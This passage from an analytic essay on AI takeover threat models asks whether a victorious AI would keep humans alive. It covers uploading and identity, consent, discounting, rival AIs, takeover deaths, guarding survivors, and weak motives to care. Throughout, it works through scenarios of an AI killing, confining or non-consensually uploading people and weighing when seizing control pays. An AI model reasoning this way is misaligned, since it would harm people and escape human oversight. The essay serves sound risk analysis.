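Even if an AI ran uploads of all eight billion people and every upload reported feeling fine, people would disagree about whether anyone had survived. Some would say a person survives only if the same living body does. Others would say the person's mind continues if the upload has their memories and character and got them from their brain. Many would also ask whether the person had agreed, since scanning someone who begged to be left alone looks a lot like killing them. A stored scan also has no experiences unless a computer runs it.

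| Case | Same living body | Mind continues | Person agreed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running upload, with consent | No | Yes, if the scan is good enough | Yes | Yes |
| Running upload, without consent | No | Yes, if the scan is good enough | No, but might accept it later | Yes |
| Paused scan | No | Only if someone runs it | Perhaps | No |
| Person rebuilt from records | No | As far as the records go | Only if they agreed in advance | Yes |

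None of the four cases meets the living-body criterion, so the other columns don't matter to anyone who thinks survival requires the body.

### The living body

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the claim that people are human animals, a view he concedes is deeply unpopular. He argues that a human animal is sitting in your chair, and that it can think because it has a working brain. But you are the one thinking there, so you are the animal unless two thinkers are sitting in the chair.

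An animal can lose a leg or its memory and still be the same animal, but it can't become a computer program. If Olson is right, everyone in a shelter has survived, including people in a coma, and every upload is a new being that wrongly remembers having had a body. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), he questions whether transferring information could move a human being into a computer. He then asks whether uploading might serve people's interests just as well even if it doesn't transfer them into the computer.

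Transplants are a problem for Olson's view. Suppose surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body. Most people would expect you to wake up in the new body with your memories and plans. Olson has to say that you stay behind, as a living body that can no longer think. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has some reason to care more about the mind than the animal. But a transplant moves the brain tissue itself, while a scan copies only information about it, so this doesn't show that uploading would preserve the mind.

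### The continuing mind

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell in it. The machine sends this information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy from new material. Some people think he would wake up on Mars, having travelled there very fast, while others think he would have made a terrible mistake by using the machine.

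Parfit thinks that people care too much about whether the man on Mars is really him. Suppose each half of someone's brain went into a different body, and both patients woke up with that person's memories. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. But if only one of them had woken up, that would have counted as survival, so it would be strange to call the double result as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and someone later. In *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007), he argues that these links still matter even when the question of identity has no definite answer. His 1971 paper, *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"*, had already argued that a form of "resurrection" without the same body should be considered as good as survival.

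Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, extends Parfit's reasoning to computers and also asks whether an upload would be conscious. He thinks it could be, though some theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every signal in the same way, so that the person goes on talking and behaving as before. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish when a single tiny part changed or fade while the person insisted nothing was wrong. He finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain throughout.

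Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned, and Chalmers finds good arguments on both sides. Suppose a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him, then runs the scan. The biological Dave keeps his belongings and friends, and most people would call the upload a copy. If the upload isn't Dave while his body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that body could make the upload Dave.

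On the other hand, suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that works the same way. After a hundred months, none of the original is left, but he doesn't seem to have died in any single month. It would be odd if he could survive this over eight years but not over a few hours or seconds, and replacing his whole brain at once is the limiting case of speeding up the process.

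Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the argument about the copy as Parfit would, that Dave survives as both the original and the copy. A pessimist can answer the argument about gradual replacement by saying that the stages in between matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one stays the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to upload it. He considers gradual replacement the safest method.

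If an AI in a hurry preserved people's brains first and scanned them later, only stored data would link each brain to its upload. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that a person could be transmitted this way only if a mind were an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is one particular thing, so he thinks they rule uploading out.

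### What philosophers and neuroscientists think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers, 23% of the target group, completed. About 1,000 of them answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 551 (54.2%) accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, 279 (27.5%) accepted or leaned towards the view that it is survival, and 187 (18.4%) gave some other answer.

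Even so, 43.7% of respondents in the same survey favoured a psychological view of personal identity, and only 19.1% a biological one. Asked about Parfit's teletransporter, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death, so some philosophers seem to think a person can survive in a new body but not in a computer. Doubts about machine consciousness could explain this, since only 39.2% thought some future AI systems would be conscious.

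Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, 67% of those with a psychological view thought people would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12% of those with a biological view. Philosophers who volunteer for surveys may not be typical, and a vote can't show which side is right. But someone who predicts that everyone will survive as an upload relies on a view that most of these philosophers didn't share.

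If survival depends on the mind, the scan also has to capture enough of it. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom were specialists in how brains store memories. For a brain preserved by McIntyre and Fahy's method of chemical fixation and cooling, the median answer was a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers were split, with one cluster around 10% and another around 75%.

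In a survey of neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 40% chance that a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation with the original person's memories. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also made detailed recordings of that brain's cells. An AI with time to spare might therefore record people's brain activity before preserving them. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied. The questions also assumed ideal preservation, so the figures don't apply to brains that robots collect from corpses.

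If the structure of a brain holds what an emulation needs, nearly everyone with a well-preserved brain could come back, and otherwise nobody could. A 40% chance therefore doesn't mean that 40% of people would survive.

### Paused scans and rebuilt people

A pause alone doesn't kill anyone. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that long-term memories can survive this. Chalmers compares reactivating a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. But doctors intend to wake their patients, whereas an AI might never run a scan, and Greenblatt counts uploads that stay paused forever as deaths.

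On this view, whether a scanned person has survived depends on whether anyone later runs the scan. Suppose an AI stores eight billion scans, with a 10% chance that all of them will be run and a 90% chance that none will. The expected number of survivors is 800 million, but the actual number will be either eight billion or zero, and nobody could tell which by examining the archive.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years of the takeover and as a result of it. If the scans first ran after 1,000 years, his rule about paused uploads suggests that the people scanned had never died, although nobody had been alive in the ordinary sense for centuries. Soares raises a more extreme case, in which someone's copy starts running billions of years later in an alien zoo.

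Whether a person rebuilt from records has been kept alive depends on how much the records contain. Chalmers thinks people will probably judge such a reconstruction as they judge ordinary uploading. If a superintelligence rebuilt Einstein's mind from records, optimists would say he had woken from a long coma, and pessimists would say the AI had at best made a copy of him. But Chalmers is discussing a reconstruction that works just as the original did, and if the records had gaps, the AI would have to guess what was missing.

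Parfit holds that psychological links come in degrees, so a rebuilt person could have part of what matters in survival. She might have the original woman's opinions and sense of humour but an invented childhood. The AI could build two versions with different childhoods that fitted the records equally well, and neither would have the better claim to be her. Greenblatt's definition of extinction doesn't count simulated humans who aren't really "downstream" of people alive now. Someone rebuilt from a diary is downstream of its writer in one sense, so the definition doesn't settle whether she counts.

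### Consent

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. This holds even if the person objects only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. He also counts people as killed if an AI rewires their brains to approve of it, even if their bodies stay alive.

Taken literally, Greenblatt's rule confuses dying with being wronged. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient but doesn't necessarily kill them, and someone who agrees to a lethal injection still dies. The rule could also count an upload as dead even though the upload had spent a century hating its simulation. It makes more sense as a way of counting outcomes that people would consider about as bad as death. If Parfit is right that there is sometimes no definite answer to whether someone is the same person,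 people's own attitudes are a reasonable way to decide the unclear cases.

It is less clear whose reflection should count. An upload would feel like the same person whether or not the original had agreed, so its later approval is weak evidence that the original survived. The AI might also decide on people's behalf. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that claims to know better than people themselves do what they would want after thinking about it for a month.

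Some people might refuse no matter how long they thought about it. Another commenter expects that many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, gives this some support. Those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve of uploading. But the study measured moral approval, and someone could disapprove of uploading while believing people would survive it.

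Even if people clearly agreed to be uploaded, their agreement might count for little. One critic of Greenblatt's view describes an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, life at an ordinary standard, and life as an upload at a standard perhaps a thousand times higher. The critic thinks most people would choose uploading on reflection, but calls this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". With their present beliefs, most would consider uploading closer to death than to staying alive.

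Patients give valid consent to amputations they need to stay alive. But the surgeon didn't cause the gangrene, whereas the AI would have caused the danger and could have slowed down to avoid it. People's consent to being scanned would carry more weight if the AI also offered them a decent life in their own bodies.

### How the choice changes the count

Suppose an AI scans all eight billion people and runs faithful uploads of them. Two billion agreed beforehand, three billion objected but would accept it on reflection, and three billion would never accept it.

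| Test of survival | Survivors |
|---|---|
| The living body continues | None |
| The mind continues, and the person agreed beforehand | 2 billion |
| The mind continues, and the person agreed or would accept it on reflection | 5 billion |
| The mind continues, with or without consent | 8 billion |

Two people could agree on everything the AI did and still disagree about whether everyone died or everyone survived. If the AI never ran the scans, nobody would have survived by any of these tests. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if every human is dead, so a single contented upload would prevent extinction even if everyone else had died.

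Soares gives such cases little weight. In a reply that Greenblatt copied under his own notes for Redwood Research, Soares discusses an AI that sells backups of people to aliens. He is happy to acknowledge the possibility, but he doesn't think it belongs in an explanation of the basic danger, because it is too exotic and he expects most versions to involve a step that most people would call death. The survey of philosophers gives his view some support, since about twice as many called uploading death as called it survival.

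Greenblatt says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his estimates much. He expects an AI that spares people to do so largely because it respects their wishes, and keeping their bodies alive takes few extra resources. He thinks such an AI would avoid uploading people who regard that as death, unless it had no better option. If he is right, few people will be uploaded against their will.

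The critic who doubts the value of consent considers the definition of death much more central. In the critic's view, keeping people fully alive in their bodies is a very specific outcome, and an AI would more plausibly store or upload them. Whether nearly everyone had lived or died would then depend on the definition. In a later comment revising his estimates, Greenblatt also gives the definition more weight. He writes that the details of what counts as extinction "might matter a bunch" and that his uncertainty about them explains much of the revision.

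## How haste, conflict and rival AIs raise the cost

The low estimates from Greenblatt and Christiano apply to an AI that doesn't mind waiting, has no serious competitors and has already won. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, keeping people alive can require the AI to give up far more than a billionth of what it values. An AI with a motive strong enough to save everyone under those conditions might then save almost nobody.

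### Impatience

A patient AI loses only 1 part in 66 billion by waiting a month, because nearly all the galaxies will still be within reach. An impatient AI also minds that everything arrives later. Suppose it discounts the future at 5% a year, so that a resource it gets next year is worth 1/1.05 of the same resource now. A delay pushes back everything it will ever get, so the whole total shrinks in the same proportion:

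share lost = 1 − 1.05^(−years of delay)

For one month, this comes to 0.41%, or about 1 part in 250. The table applies the formula to delays from earlier sections.

| Delay | Patient AI loses | AI discounting at 5% a year loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (Greenblatt's figure for uploads) | 1 part in 1 trillion | 1 part in 3,700 |
| 19 days (shelters for everyone after eight doublings) | 1 part in 100 billion | 1 part in 390 |
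| 1 year (Greenblatt's probable limit for an intact Earth) | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 1 part in 21 |
| 3 years (his outer limit for an intact Earth) | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 1 part in 7 |

An intact Earth is the first option to require more than the AI would give up, followed by shelters for everyone and then by uploads. If this AI would give up a billionth of what it values, it would wait about two-thirds of a second. Once its industry has doubled eight times, it could produce enough building material in that time to shelter about 3,000 people. If it would give up a millionth, it would wait eleven minutes, long enough to produce the material for about three million people.

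Permanent gifts also take a larger share of the AI's wealth. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, a star that takes a thousand years to reach is worth practically nothing to it, so its wealth consists of the Sun and a few hundred stars' worth of nearby resources. Giving people the Sun forever would take more than a thousandth of that wealth, though giving them only the sunlight that reaches Earth would still take a negligible share.

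Much milder impatience would also upset the low estimates. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that a small motive to keep people alive may not save them if the AI would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year is enough to make a month's loss that large. At that rate, a resource obtained 58,000 years from now is worth half as much as one obtained today. An AI with this discount rate would be extraordinarily patient by human standards, but it would still care very little about other galaxies.

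It is unclear whether AIs will discount this way. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models compared $1,000 now with other amounts up to five years later. Among the models that answered consistently, the larger ones tended to discount hyperbolically, as people do. A hyperbolic discounter cares a lot whether something arrives today or next month, but hardly at all whether it arrives in ten billion years or a month after that. If an AI discounted galaxies like this, distant ones would still make up most of its wealth, and it would lose about as little from a month's delay as a patient AI would. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which offered models smaller sums, found no consistent discounting in most of them. Answers about hypothetical money are also weak evidence about how a superintelligence would discount.

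Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially if much of the value is lost to discounting by the time it wins, and it is more likely to accept a deal from people. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, a takeover that takes ten years is worth 39% less to it than an immediate one.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a simple model of the first point. At each step, an AI earns a reward and people may shut it down. It can instead seize control, which always succeeds but carries a one-time penalty. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's, it gains up to 49 steps of reward by seizing control. If it values each step's reward at only 90% of the previous one's, it would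 lose slightly even without the penalty. But if the chance of shutdown were 50%, even this more impatient AI would gain seven steps of reward. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might therefore attempt a takeover even if it cares very little about the distant future.

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that people could offer an impatient AI computing time or other near-term rewards, which are often cheap and easier for it to verify than distant promises. But Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* expects people to withhold most of the payment until they can check that the AI kept its side of the deal, which would suit only an AI willing to wait.

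Greenblatt's reply suggests that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, but it doesn't help people if one does. A patient AI might also hurry, to avoid losing what it has. If it faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being destroyed before its probes left, a month's delay would reduce what it could expect to gain by about 1 part in 12,000. Another AI would be an obvious source of such danger.

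### Rival AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If all the AIs expand a few days sooner, the total resources they eventually obtain hardly change, but an AI that gets a few days ahead of the others may end up with a much larger share.

Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and one stops for 19 days to shelter everyone. Its rival ends up with 55% more industry. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their industry, the AI that stopped gets 39% of it instead of 50%. It gets 21% if they double every ten days, and it may get nothing if they fight.

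An intact Earth is again the first option lost, because one AI can't preserve the climate while another keeps heating it. An AI that stopped after four doublings while its rival continued to eight would have a sixteenth of its rival's industry, and the planet would be ruined anyway. It could still build shelters without its rival's help, but it would fall behind. Preserving brains would set it back less. If that used 1% of its industry once, its share would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, which is still more than two million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. In a race this close, an AI that gave up only a billionth of everything within reach could shelter fewer than 100 people.

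Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the competition may end before any AI has to choose between winning and sheltering people. The danger is greatest when several AIs stay evenly matched while their industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

The AIs could solve this problem by agreeing to pause for the same length of time. Their shares would stay the same, and patient AIs would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month. Only one of them would have to care about people, because it could compensate the others for their tiny losses.

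They would still need a way to make the agreement hold. Redwood Research uses the political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for costly wars to ask why people and AIs might fail to make a deal, and the same explanations apply to AIs dealing with each other. Each side may hide its strength, the sides may want something they can't divide, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises. Like Fearon, Redwood Research thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare.

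Trust is hardest when one side is growing faster than the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that fear of Russia's growing power helped push Germany into the First World War. Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power later. An AI about to overtake its rival would have the same problem. A pause would therefore work best if the AIs could inspect each other's factories and punish a cheater before it got far enough ahead to ignore the punishment.

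AIs might be able to bind themselves to promises in ways that governments can't. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that the same ability may also let them make credible threats, which makes extortion easier. If an AI were known to value people, its rivals could extort it by threatening to harm them.

Competition could also change which AIs exist. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a population in which AI variants that keep more resources for themselves displace the rest. AIs that care about people then last only if something reliably penalizes the variants that don't, such as developers retiring them or customers leaving. This is a serious problem if caring for people takes a large share of an AI's resources, but a minor one if it takes very little. Growing from one star's resources to everything within reach takes about 75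 doublings. If caring for people slowed an AI's growth by only a billionth, it would end up with about 5 parts in 100 million less than a rival that didn't care, which is far too small a gap for competition to eliminate the AIs that do.

### Deaths during the takeover

An AI that wants people alive has to start sparing them before it has won. If killing many people would make its takeover more likely to succeed, sparing them lowers its chance of success. This is true whether it later leaves the Earth intact, builds shelters or scans brains. Only an AI content to re-create people from records could avoid this added risk.

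Holding back could easily cost the AI more than everything that comes later. If it lowered the AI's chance of success from 99% to 98.9%, the AI would lose about a thousandth of what it expected to gain, a million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. He accepts that a very weak motive to keep people alive probably wouldn't prevent many of these deaths, though it might save people from the industrial expansion. The AI would probably prevent them only if keeping people alive were one of its main priorities.

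Greenblatt guesses that if the industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. He thinks it could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing victory without killing them. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people, as could an AI that held only partial power and saw people as a threat.

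One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that killing nearly everyone would help almost any AI that still had to worry about what people might do. Greenblatt answers that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. The commenter considers this a poor comparison because people who seize a country usually need people to rule over. Greenblatt points out that governments funded by mineral wealth need few of their citizens, but another commenter replies that even these governments avoid massacres for fear of sanctions, which wouldn't deter an AI.

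Greenblatt's better argument is that violence can backfire. He says that in *AI 2027*, killing people early would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AI didn't need to kill them. An AI that can build up power quietly has good reason to wait. Another commenter notes that rivals would weaken this reason, because another AI might act first.

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that a middling death toll is unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He calculates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

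Levin expects that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI in time or give it a reason to exterminate them. Billions would die as a side effect only if the AI cared enough to disarm people without killing them, but not enough to protect them from its factories. He also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit losses until they fail, and that deaths then rise very suddenly, as they can when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

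His argument about resistance is a problem for any account in which an AI shelters only some people, since the rest would have strong reason to attack it. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because wars often kill only part of a population. One participant in an earlier exchange expected, with low confidence, that a large war or a limited slaughter would kill around a billion people. Levin's 89% also seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover, since his figures give roughly that number if only the cases with more than 1% dead count, which would leave out every bloodless takeover. Greenblatt's 25% average is compatible with Levin's two extremes, because a one-in-four chance of near-total death would produce it.

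Levin's further objection applies to all the calculations of cost. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona rather than calculated what they would gain. A superintelligence that behaved this way might kill everyone even if that left it much worse off.

### Guarding the survivors

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The researcher Carl Shulman replied in a comment that AI guards would need few resources compared with the people they guarded. He added that the guards could also run people's homes and the local machinery, so much of what they used would go towards services people needed anyway.

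Soares's argument is stronger just after the AI takes power, but Shulman's is stronger once the AI's industry has grown. At a kilowatt per person, guarding everyone would take about 40% of the energy humanity uses now. If the AI's industry doubled every month, diverting that share of it just after taking power would set the AI back about three weeks. After eight doublings, the guards would need less than 0.2% of its energy, and diverting that would delay it by less than two hours. By then, it would also have far better guards.

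The amount of guarding depends on what people can do. A free civilization has laboratories, computers, armies and eight billion people who can move around and make plans in private. The AI could concentrate on chip factories and data centres, because building a rival superintelligence with anything like today's methods takes large numbers of advanced chips. But it would also have to monitor research and private computers for new methods that needed fewer chips. If other AIs were still competing with it, one of them might supply people with chips or weapons. A free civilization would then be the hardest option to guard, and an AI that feared an alliance between people and its rivals might refuse to leave people free.

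People in a shelter would be much easier to control. They would have no heavy industry, and the AI would already run the doors, the air and the power. It would still need to inspect tools and computers and prevent sabotage, but the machines that kept people alive could do most of that work. People in space habitats would be harder to control than people in a shelter, but easier than people on a free Earth. Distance would give the AI more warning of an attack, but people with their own workshops and solar collectors would have more to attack with.

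A paused scan can't plan or build anything, so the AI would only have to protect the archive from damage and theft. Running uploads could think and cooperate, perhaps faster than people with bodies, and might look for flaws in the software that confined them. The AI could limit that risk by isolating their computer or pausing them.

An AI worried about its first months in power could begin with strict controls and relax them as it grew stronger. Mohseni cites the argument that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It could confiscate advanced chips at first and later return most of people's freedom with little loss to itself. Restoring that freedom would be much harder if it had moved people into shelters and let the surface become uninhabitable, and impossible for anyone it had killed.

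## What an AI with a weak motive would provide

A patient AI with no serious rivals could probably keep everyone alive using less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. Even a weak motive, one for which the AI would give up only a tiny share of what it has, might therefore be enough to save humanity. But an AI willing to give up several times the resources needed to keep Earth intact could still keep only a few thousand people in a shelter, if that were all it wanted.

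### A rule for choosing

Suppose that for each option, the AI knows the largest share of its resources it would give up to have that option rather than nothing. It subtracts the share the option would actually take, and picks the option with the most left over:

net value = the most it would give up − what it has to give up

If every option comes out below zero, it does nothing and people die.

The table applies this rule to three AIs. The first respects what existing people want, the second wants some humans to exist, and the third wants to keep information about humans. Each would give up at most a billionth of its reachable resources, or 1,000 trillionths. The share of resources lost to each option, also in trillionths, is based on the delays in earlier sections: a year for an intact Earth, 19 days for shelters for everyone, eight seconds for a shelter for 40,000 people, and two days for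 brain scans. The values are only illustrations.

| Option | Cost | Respects existing people's wishes | Wants some humans to exist | Wants information about humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth | 180 | 1,000 − 180 = 820 | 1,000 − 180 = 820 | 500 − 180 = 320 |
| Shelters for everyone | 10 | 600 − 10 = 590 | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | 400 − 10 = 390 |
| Shelter for 40,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
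| Scans of everyone | 1 | 200 − 1 = 199 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1,000 − 1 = 999 |
| What the AI picks | | Intact Earth | Shelter for 40,000 | Scans of everyone |

The first AI values shelters less than the Earth because people in them would lose the living world and nearly all their independence. It values scans even less because many people would regard a scan as death. The second AI doesn't care who exists or how many, so it values every option with living humans equally. The third wants people's memories, which would disappear as people died unless scans preserved them.

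All three have budgets more than five times what an intact Earth requires, but only the first would provide one. The second would let nearly everyone die, because the small shelter already fully satisfies its motive. Preserving the Earth would take another 180 trillionths and add nothing it values. An AI provides a better option only if, given its motive, the improvement is worth more to it than the extra resources required.

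People behave like this too. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky points out that Bernard Arnault won't give a stranger $77. A commenter replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times that sum. But he gave it to causes he cared about, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, so his generosity doesn't help people whose causes he wouldn't pick.

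The strength of the motive still matters. Suppose shelters are always worth 60% as much to the respectful AI as an intact Earth, and scans 20%, as in the table. If the AI would give up more than 425 trillionths for an intact Earth, it preserves the Earth. Between 23 and 425 trillionths it builds shelters, between 5 and 23 it scans people, and below 5 it does nothing. At 300, it would be willing to give up what preserving the Earth requires, but it gains more on balance by building shelters.

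An AI could also have several of these motives at once. One that respected people's wishes and wanted information about them might leave the Earth intact and scan people only when they died of old age.

### A small share or a small amount

Each AI in the table has a fixed-share motive, meaning it would give up a billionth of its resources, however large that amount turned out to be. The top comment on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argues that an AI could care slightly without having this kind of motive. If preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, the AI still loses a whole galaxy of a hundred billion suns, which it could do a great deal with.

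The commenter compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. An AI with a linear motive, for which a second galaxy is worth as much as the first, would do the same. It might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but another commenter points out that it doesn't face that choice, because the universe without people would also have more computers.

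By Ord's figures, a linear AI would accept a year's delay to keep Earth intact only if it valued each of eight billion people more than what it could make from 23 to 2,300 stars. Even the two-day delay for brain scans would lose it at least a billion stars.

The size of the universe therefore matters to a linear AI in a way it doesn't to one with a fixed-share motive. If an AI could never leave the solar system, sparing the Earth would take less than a billionth of the Sun's remaining light, including the light lost during a year's delay and the light that falls on the planet. A linear AI that valued people's survival as much as a billionth of that light would spare them. If it then learned that it could reach billions of galaxies, it would let them die, even though it cared about them as much as before.

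Greenblatt replies that by slight caring, he means the AI would give up a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how rich it was. He isn't assuming that it gets less out of each additional galaxy or that it likes variety. He considers this kind of caring fairly natural, since even people with utilitarian leanings probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He would call the fruit buyer's attitude to apples a slight preference, and he agrees that a preference like that could be outweighed by the vastness of the galaxies.

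The commenter still thought that relative caring describes people well, and perhaps minds made up of competing parts, but is a poor fit for an AI trained by rewards. Someone else objected more strongly that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share people's scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a thousand lives as about a million. They argued that a mind that ignored quantities in general would be bad at many other things. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences could be very inhuman and still not be linear.

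He is right that a fixed-share motive doesn't require bad arithmetic. Suppose an AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last, and it gets some extra satisfaction if people live. The two kinds of AI would then decide as follows:

linear AI: spare people if their value > share lost × total resources

logarithmic AI: spare people if their value > share lost (approximately)

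Under the second rule, the logarithmic AI loses the same small amount of satisfaction from giving up a billionth of what it has, whether it has a planet or the universe. Its preferences are consistent, and it understands how much larger the universe is.

This shows that such an AI is possible, not that training would produce one. If people offer AIs a guaranteed share of resources, the ones that try to seize power anyway are more likely to be linear. Given a choice between a guaranteed thousandth of everything and a 1-in-100 chance of getting it all, a linear AI would gamble. The logarithmic AI would take the thousandth if losing would leave it with almost nothing.

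Today's chatbots don't provide much evidence either way. The top comment describes a hypothetical model that chooses somewhat randomly but usually picks what it cares about more. It might occasionally pick "preserve the Earth" if asked to choose in a single step, but a long plan would give it many chances to change its mind. If it had a 1% chance of sticking with preservation at each of five steps, it would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, and that its reasons for acting nice might stop applying once it could reshape the world.

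### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano reasons from humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. In a long exchange with Soares, he uses "kindness" to mean helping whatever weak beings exist to get what they want. He thinks people give much more than a millionth of their resources to this. A millionth is $100 million a year on the scale he uses in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care a little, but not one as low as 10%.

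Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, lived among allies, used empathy to predict one another and invented religions. Christiano thinks such a long list makes kindness seem less like a fluke, because other minds will have their own circumstances that could lead to it. Companies train language models to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind, which he thinks is at least as promising a route to kindness as evolution was.

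Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped people while they were not yet very clever, and it might eventually have removed their kindness if it had continued. Training, however, continues to shape AIs as they get smarter. But he thinks this would eliminate kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage during training.

People's treatment of animals complicates Christiano's argument. A commenter points out that people devote far more resources to meat, cheese and eggs than to protecting animals, so their small amount of kindness is easily outweighed. Christiano answers that people kill cows for something they want and wouldn't kill them for arbitrarily small gains. That may be enough if the AI is patient, since it would gain very little by killing people. An AI that was impatient or facing competition would gain more, and humanity's position would be more like that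 of cows.

Another commenter doubts that human kindness is consistent enough to copy. St Francis preached to animals, while Spinoza saw nothing wrong with using them as people pleased. Gandhi and Hitler each persuaded millions of fairly ordinary people to follow them. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up any of these attitudes, including one that excluded humanity from the group it cared about.

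Yudkowsky and Soares were less hopeful in 2025. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's online supplement, says that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. They accept that an idea like "free people getting what they want" appears in its training text, but they suspect that picking up values from whatever one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and tribal life. An AI that did learn this way might care about Hell as much as Heaven unless something also made it favour the ideas people like. They mostly expect any such value to disappear once the AI starts to examine and modify itself.

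Respect for boundaries is a different motive from affection for humans. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks that AIs trained on human culture could easily learn to leave other beings alone. This would give them a reason not to harm existing humans, but no reason to create any, and it would protect a species of intelligent octopuses just as well. The commenter suggests that earlier, messier AIs would have this attitude and would refuse to build a successor that offended their principles. The argument doesn't assume that a superintelligence would naturally have it.

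This is close to the motive of the first AI in the table, and it avoids some difficult questions about what people really want. In the discussion of Christiano's argument, Vladimir Nesov suggests strict non-intervention as a first approximation. The AI would let people and their surroundings carry on without outside influence. But an AI that builds a Dyson swarm has to do more than leave people alone, because the swarm's infrared could kill them. The earlier AIs would also have to be much better than people are now at passing their values on to more powerful successors.

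### When something else suits the AI better

Soares's main objection is that a weak preference about humans would probably become distorted. In his reply to Greenblatt's notes, he says that existing people probably wouldn't satisfy it best. Under the choice rule, this matters even if keeping people takes few resources. Suppose the second AI in the table would give up 1,100 trillionths for 40,000 humans with redesigned personalities. It would choose them over ordinary humans, because both options take almost nothing, so its choice depends on which it likes more.

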